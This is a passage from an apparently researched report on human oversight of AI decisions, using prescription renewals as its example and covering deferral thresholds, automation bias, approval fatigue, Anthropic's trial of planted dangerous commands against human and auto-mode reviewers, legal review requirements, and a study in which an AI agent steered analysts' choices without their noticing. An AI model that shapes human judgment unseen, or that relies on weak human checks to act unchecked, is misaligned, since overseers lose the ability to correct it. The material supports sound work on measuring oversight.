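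CoDoC's results come from simulations with past cases. The radiologists had given their opinions without knowing that a system would select some cases for them, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. But deferral may change how people behave. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model. A clinic therefore needs to measure its doctors' performance on the cases the system sends them.

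Sun and colleagues later tested learning to defer on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The ordinary version, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone and almost the same as the radiologists (91.9%). When the team added a third option, in which the radiologist also sees the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. This large gain comes from a small dataset, and the team had to pool the opinions of up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the result may not hold for a hospital with one radiologist on duty.

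### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A clinic does not have to take the system's probabilities at face value. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for setting a threshold that keeps the average error within a chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. For renewals, it would work like this:

1. The clinic collects past requests for which it knows the right decision and which the developer did not use to train the system.
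2. For each possible confidence threshold, it counts the wrong renewals that the system would have sent without asking.
3. It chooses the least strict threshold at which (wrong renewals + 1) ÷ (requests + 1) is no more than the limit.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next renewal will be wrong. It also sets a minimum sample size. For a limit of 0.05%, the clinic needs at least 1,999 requests even if the system would have made no errors, and 3,999 if it would have made one. If no threshold passes, the system should defer every request.

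The guarantee holds only on average, over many possible samples of past cases as well as over new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal polyp that software failed to mark on an image. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual runs must have exceeded 10%. A clinic has only one sample of past cases, so its own error rate could exceed the limit. The guarantee also doesn't extend to any particular group, such as patients with kidney disease.

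The method also requires a measure of loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The number of wrong renewals the system sends meets this condition, because a stricter system sends fewer renewals. The error rate among the renewals it sends does not always meet it, because a stricter threshold may remove proportionally more correct renewals than wrong ones. The two measures can also differ widely in size. If the system sends a tenth of requests itself, its errors could amount to 0.05% of all requests but 0.5% of the renewals it sends. A clinic that wants to limit the error rate among sent renewals cannot use the basic method unchanged.

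Above all, the method assumes that future cases resemble past ones or, more precisely, that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the statistics. The changes that make the clinics' test results out of date, such as a new drug on the list, can also break this assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that the assumption may fail in practice and extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. A clinic can instead recalculate the threshold on new cases whenever it has to repeat its tests.

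### When AI alone beats an assisted doctor

The cost formula takes the catch rate as given. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a person might barely improve an AI's results, or even make them worse. In its model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, but treats the recommendation as independent evidence even though the person and the AI have partly relied on the same information.

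One of their examples shows why independent evidence matters. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI repeats what the doctor inferred from the same blood test, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will wrongly put it at 83%.

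The model deals with estimating an unknown quantity. The doctor and the AI each see some of the clues in a shared pool, and *precision* measures how accurate their evidence is. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where the doctor's own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with. The thresholds give the AI's precision as a multiple of the doctor's.

| Share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
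|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

If the overlap is large, showing the doctor the AI's advice is never the best option. At 67%, it is best only while the AI's precision is fairly close to the doctor's, because a weaker AI makes her decisions worse and a stronger one does better alone. At 45%, even a weak AI helps her, and showing her its advice remains best until the AI is much more precise than she is. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually perform best if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better.

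That conclusion holds only if the doctor keeps double-counting the shared evidence. If she weighed it perfectly, AI alone would never be better than the two together. The model also assumes normally distributed evidence and squared errors, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. It treats too high a dose as just as bad as one equally far too low, which describes many drugs poorly. The model leaves out the time the doctor spends, and the team has not tested it on data.

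The thresholds in the table are therefore no basis for a clinic's policy, but the idea of overlap is useful when choosing a reviewer. A doctor who reads the same summary as the system has little independent evidence. A pharmacist who phones the patient may learn something that isn't in the record, such as that she stopped taking the tablets a month ago because they made her dizzy.

### More confidence for more serious actions

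*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an organisation has authorised an agent to take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent has understood the task, is relying on acceptable evidence, is using a permitted method, and has the authority to act. In the paper's example, a travel agent program may rebook a domestic flight by itself if the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must refer an international trip to a person.

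An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability that they do. This minimum must never fall as the action becomes more severe. The cost formula similarly requires more certainty when an error would cost more. If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the system must be at least 99.4% sure before acting alone when an error would cost $1,000, 99.94% sure when it would cost $10,000, and 99.994% sure when it would cost $100,000.

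The proposal checks whether an action was authorised, which the formula does not, and an action can be correct without being authorised. Suppose the clinic has withdrawn a drug from the automatic list, but the agent is using last month's version and renews the drug at exactly the dose a doctor would have chosen. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but under the delegation envelope it is a failure because the agent relied on outdated evidence and had no authority to renew the drug.

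Armesto and Kolb do not say how quickly the required confidence should rise. Their definition would permit the same minimum for every action, so a deployer still needs an estimate of how bad each outcome would be, or a risk tolerance, to set the levels. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both authors disclose that they are executives at a software company that builds related products.

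Two suggested measurements would be useful at a clinic. The *false-autonomy rate* counts unauthorised actions that the agent took without asking, and the *over-escalation rate* counts cases that it referred although it had authority to act. An agent that refers every case would have a false-autonomy rate of zero but a very high over-escalation rate. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) adds *missed support*, which occurs when an agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. In its example, an agent confidently classifies a patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy and never seeks the support available to it.

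### How the calculation goes wrong

**Overconfidence.** Suppose the system estimates a 0.05% chance of error when the true chance is 0.5%. Its estimate is below the clinic's 0.0625% threshold with the better reviewer, so it acts without a $5 review that would have prevented $40 of expected harm.

A chatbot's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models whether images from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. For patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, the team looked for a confidence threshold above which no more than 5% of a model's answers were wrong. No model had one, even though the team could choose the threshold after seeing the results. With a limit of 10%, the best model could answer for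 24.4% of the images and every other model for at most 2.5%. One medical model stated an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the abnormal images.

Recalibrating the scores would not have fixed this. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, lowering every 95% to 60% brings its stated confidence closer to its average accuracy but doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. The tested models were small ones that anyone can download, so the results don't show how well the best current systems would do. A deployer can run the same test on any system before relying on its stated confidence.

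**Unfamiliar cases.** Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also showed the models scans of healthy volunteers. One model was wrong on fewer than 5% of these, so it met the stricter limit without deferring any. But it missed 58% of the abnormal images from glioma patients and wrongly reported an abnormality in more than a third of their other images. A hospital that tested the model only on healthy people would not have found either problem.

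Confidence scores may not show that the patients have changed, so a clinic should not rely on them to detect unfamiliar cases. It can check separately whether a request resembles those in its tests, for example by requiring approval for any drug, age group or laboratory that the tests did not include. Learning from local cases may also help. One diagnostic AI became less accurate on a new US population, but CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the clinicians after learning from cases there. A hospital would need to have its own local cases before it could use CoDoC this way.

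**Unpriced harms.** L includes only the harms the deployer counts. If the clinic leaves out a patient's suffering, or the chance that she stops trusting her doctors and avoids care, L is too low and the system will act without approval too often. Raising L from $10,000 to $100,000 would cut the threshold from 0.0625% to 0.00625%. Because the clinic pays for the reviews, someone not responsible for that budget should set L, and the clinic should repeat the calculation with higher values to see whether the decision changes.

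Some harms are better handled with a fixed rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent must ask before taking an irreversible action even when it is highly confident. However, the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so a person would have to approve every emailed appointment reminder. A clinic could apply the irreversibility condition only to actions that could cause death or lasting injury, and use the cost and tolerance tests for the rest.

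## How well human reviewers catch errors

If the clinic group's system gets 0.1% of renewals wrong, its doctors have to stop at least half of those errors to stay within the group's limit. Counting signatures can't show whether they do. Approving a correct renewal only makes the patient wait, so the value of approval depends on how often a doctor refuses a wrong one. To do that reliably, she needs:

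- *Time*. If she clears 60 renewals in a ten-minute gap between patients, she has ten seconds for each.
- *Competence*. She has to know, for example, that a common antibiotic can push potassium dangerously high in a patient who takes certain blood pressure tablets.
- *Independent information*. If she sees only the system's summary, she can judge whether the summary supports a renewal but not whether it is accurate.
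- *Authority to refuse*. A temporary doctor who must ring the medical director before blocking a renewal will probably block fewer.
- *Few enough cases*. Nobody reads the two-hundredth request of the day as carefully as the first.

A clinic can provide all five on the day it switches the system on and lose them within months.

### How attention wears away

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Overlooked problems are probably the greater worry with prescription renewals, since a system that has missed a dangerous blood result will present the request as routine.

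*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests. If 0.1% of prescription renewals are wrong, a doctor who handles 5,000 a year will see about five wrong ones. Careful reading therefore almost never changes the outcome, and if she misses an error, she may not find out for months, if ever.

People often miss rare errors, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors when the system is more accurate, because its errors are rarer.

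### The Claude Code trial

The largest recent test of approval comes from software development. In Claude Code, an Anthropic product, an AI agent writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent must request approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August.

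A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, users should approve about 97% of them. Testing whether users read the commands requires showing them one they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

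The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which would make the decline look larger than it is.

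Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the trial to announce that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. The same announcement promotes longer uninterrupted sessions and reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also omits a figure that any buyer would need, which is how often auto mode blocks safe commands. A checker that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. (One customer, Gusto, reports a block in about 10% of sessions, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.)

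Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, it found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

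These doubts don't account for the size of the gap in the controlled trial. Even if auto mode blocks too much, the testers approved six of every seven clearly dangerous commands. Fatigue also leads some people to remove the check. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

### What a coding test can show about medicine

A clinic can't use 13.6% as its own catch rate. The testers had no stake in the project. A doctor who knows the patient and is accountable for the prescription has much more reason to read it, and has years of training in what to look for.

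In another respect, the testers had the easier job, because they could see the danger in the command itself. When a doctor reviews a wrong renewal, the drug and dose may match the last prescription, and the reason to refuse may be a blood result on another screen. A doctor's catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than the testers'.

The trial's method applies to other settings better than its catch rate does. Before the trial, Anthropic knew only that users approved nearly everything, just as many clinics know only that their doctors sign nearly everything. The trial measured the catch rate by planting one request per person and counting how many people caught it.

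### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments more often test whether clinicians follow wrong advice than whether they veto a wrong action. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

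In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. The table shows the results of both studies by the readers' experience.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal without AI | The same scans rated normal with a false AI finding |
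|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion they were shown was wrong. The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm, because it is measured against their accuracy with correct suggestions, which may have helped them, rather than their accuracy without any suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

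Experience helped in both studies, but it is not a dependable safeguard. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. A possible explanation is that they relaxed when the software marked nothing. An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review supports this explanation. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39% when they used it.

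Warnings may not help reviewers much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make it harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

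Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the cases contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, they did so by about 28 points on average. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial shows that it did not fully protect them from the errors, but it does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

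A longer explanation may not help either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not improve it significantly compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Beginners are the most likely to be swayed, so the result may not hold for doctors, but many hospitals let junior staff do the first check.

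### Influence that the reviewer doesn't notice

A reviewer can't correct for an influence she is unaware of. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) described a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (summarised in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The work included choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this.

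The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts sided with the agent in 86% of their analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts also had to recommend whether to continue the programme. The agent's preference on that question had no statistically significant effect on their recommendations. But its preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A person who approves only the last step may therefore be endorsing a conclusion that the agent's earlier choices largely determined.

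Both options were defensible each time, so the trial did not measure how many errors the analysts would have caught. It does cast doubt on the common practice of checking reviewers by asking for their reasons, because the reasons the analysts gave mostly did not show where their decisions had come from. Sánchez supports asking clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, which would at least make disagreements visible. But a doctor who writes "renewal is appropriate, potassium normal" may have reached that conclusion herself or may be repeating what she read on the screen.

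### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A doctor who no longer assesses renewals herself may become worse at recognising a bad one. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sánchez, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI could explain some of the fall.

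A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

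The Norwegian trial has the stronger design because it was prospective and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The two studies also tested different situations, because the Polish centres kept using AI for other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A clinic that leaves its system running is closer to the Polish case. It is too early to assume that reviewers will lose their skill, but it is reasonable to have them assess some renewals from scratch and track the results.

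### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

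In a later medical trial that fits this pattern, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a more encouraging later trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and says that training or a more collaborative way of working may increase the benefit.

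Newer studies include a large trial in ordinary care, which Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments could not offer. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. According to Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Radiologists working with AI were clearly better than the existing service. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added.

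These averages are only partly relevant to a doctor who can veto a renewal. Suppose she blocks 200 correct renewals for each dangerous one she stops. She is less accurate overall than the system, but she may still prevent more harm than she causes. The clinic needs to know both her overall accuracy and which errors she stops.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In the 2022 article on NIST's reading list, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial system. When the system fails, blame tends to fall on the official who approved the decision, who had little chance of preventing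 the error, rather than on the people who chose the system.

A case in Sánchez's review shows how this could happen in medicine. Hundreds of US hospitals had deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not see the overall pattern. A hospital could have described the system as overseen by humans because a doctor reviewed every alert, but that doctor still would not have known about the patients the model never flagged.

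Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency starts using the algorithm.

His argument is strongest against organisations that use human approval as a substitute for testing. It is weaker as a case against human review in general. Even the Claude Code testers stopped one dangerous command in seven, and some reviewers do much better, as the experienced readers of brain scans did. Review can also improve with better design. The evidence for the main designs is uneven, and none removes the need to measure the catch rate before relying on it. (Who bears legal responsibility for a reviewer's mistake is a separate question.)

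### Judging before seeing the answer

The simplest change is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

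Reviewers who decide first can still be swayed by the system's answer. When analysts in Anthropic's trial had already taken a side, the agent's preference made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch. A clinic should therefore record the doctor's first answer and send any disagreement with the system to a second person, so that the doctor cannot quietly change her answer to match.

If the approval queue contains only prescription renewals that the system would approve, the doctor knows the system's recommendation before she opens the record. The clinic can conceal it by mixing in requests that the system would refuse, but she would then have to assess each one herself, which takes about as much time as having no system. This design is best kept for high-risk renewals, and for a small random sample of the rest to keep her in practice.

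### Planting test errors

A clinic can measure its catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If it added one false request to every 200 real ones, its doctors would see 500 tests over 100,000 renewals. If they stopped 400, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. At $5 a review, the tests would add $2,500 to the $500,000 review bill, plus the cost of writing them.

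The results are much less precise for any one doctor. If she handles 5,000 renewals, she sees 25 tests, and stopping 20 of them is consistent with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 61% to 91%, so managers should be cautious about ranking doctors by their scores. The tests also have to resemble the system's real errors. A dose ten times too high is easy to spot, and a clinic that planted only mistakes of that kind would overestimate how many real errors its doctors catch. The software must stop every planted renewal from reaching the pharmacy, even if a doctor approves it.

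Test errors might also improve attention by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback did help people find rare ones afterwards. It made people more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one. A doctor trained this way may therefore block more correct renewals, so the clinic should count those too. Nobody appears to have tested the method on doctors approving an AI system's prescriptions.

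### Fewer approvals, better chosen

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Users see plans less often than requests for individual actions, and a plan contains a decision worth thinking about. For the clinic's agent, one approval of a new treatment plan may be worth more than twenty approvals of the messages and bookings that follow from it.

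Reviewers need help deciding where to look, as well as a shorter queue. Even early in their sessions, the Claude Code testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI recommendations. They randomised 72 doctors trained in using AI into two groups. Each doctor assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on the average rating from three other AI models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

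That is a useful gain for a change to the screen, though the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. A green light could make automation bias worse if all the models share the same mistake. To find out, the clinic would have to include some wrong renewals with green lights among its test errors.

The MASAI trial offers stronger evidence for concentrating human effort on the riskiest cases. Its software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found more cancers with much less reading. Since the software both sorted and marked the mammograms, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sorting.

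### Adding a second reader

If two reviewers each stop 60% of errors and miss them independently, only 16% get past both, but in practice reviewers often miss the same errors. In the Claude Code trial, testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that auto mode let through. Together, testers and auto mode caught 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% that auto mode caught alone.

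A second doctor who sees the first doctor's decision may repeat the first doctor's mistake. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The second doctor should therefore not see the first doctor's decision.

It also helps if the second reader works differently from the first. An automated check that compares each renewal with the allergy list and the latest laboratory results doesn't tire, so it can catch errors that a doctor misses late in the day. Neither the check nor a second doctor can fill gaps in the record they both rely on, but a pharmacist who speaks to the patient might.

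## Where law requires a human decision, and who is liable

A clinic whose tests show that a doctor's signature stops few errors may still have to keep it, because some laws require human involvement whether or not it makes patients safer. The laws take different forms:

- *Human decision rules* require a person to make the decision. Software may prepare the case but may not settle it.
- *Intervention rules* let a system act if a person is able to override or stop it.
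- *Authorisation rules* bar a system from acting alone until a regulator or a statute permits it.

Under a human decision rule, the law fixes the threshold for autonomous action, and test results cannot change it. Under an intervention rule, the deployer sets the threshold and can often comply by supervising the system while it acts. Under an authorisation rule, the threshold can change only after someone has obtained permission.

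### Insurers' decisions in California

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) contains a strict rule requiring human decisions. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, explain that it covers health plans, disability insurers and their contractors when they use software to review requests for treatment. Disability insurers in California include companies that sell ordinary health insurance. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the Legislature's summary, a wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime.

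Software may gather a patient's records and compare them with the insurer's criteria, but it may not deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes this as an individual determination for each plan member, so a medical director could not comply by signing one policy that covered hundreds of refusals. In a statement the California Senate published, supporters of the law argued that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's history and needs.

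SB 1120's ban lists denials, delays and modifications but not approvals. Tobey and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a ban on AI making medical necessity determinations. On the narrower reading, an insurer could let software approve a scan immediately but would need a clinician to refuse one. That difference makes sense for an insurer, because a wrong approval mostly costs it money, while a wrong refusal can harm the patient. But when a clinic renews prescriptions, which SB 1120 does not govern, the worst errors are often renewals it should have refused.

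The California law is useful only if the clinician really decides. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the law appears to forbid this even if a doctor signs every refusal. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* similarly notes that a denial cannot rest solely on an algorithm's determination. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 states more explicitly that a medical director who reviews a refusal must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

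### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The EU's data protection authorities also mention decisions that affect access to health services, which would probably include refusing to renew a prescription.

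An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore often refuse a loan automatically if the customer can ask for human intervention afterwards.

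The conditions are stricter for health data. The organisation needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards, and a contract is not enough. A European clinic that wanted to decide renewals automatically would have to meet these conditions first if the decisions counted as significant.

Article 22 still applies when human approval is only a formality. The data protection authorities expect meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

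The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, the woman could not have learned how the score worked, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

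The judgment is about credit scores, but its reasoning could extend to a hospital that buys risk scores and follows them nearly every time. To show that its staff make the decisions, the hospital would need evidence such as cases in which they looked at other information and overruled the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract, even if a person could have made them. The existing text applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt the change. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which keeps the restriction mostly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and requires safeguards for other significant automated decisions.

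US law does not generally require a person to decide a loan application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the specific main reasons, whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the best-known intervention rule. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the people who provide it must be able to:

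- understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot failures
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require approval before action. A system that sends prescription renewals while a pharmacist watches could comply if she can understand what it is doing and stop it in time. But a pharmacist who first sees a list of renewals the next morning can do neither, even with a stop button. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that the human must catch.

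The law makes one exception and requires people to decide when a system identifies someone from a distance by biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control or asylum work, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

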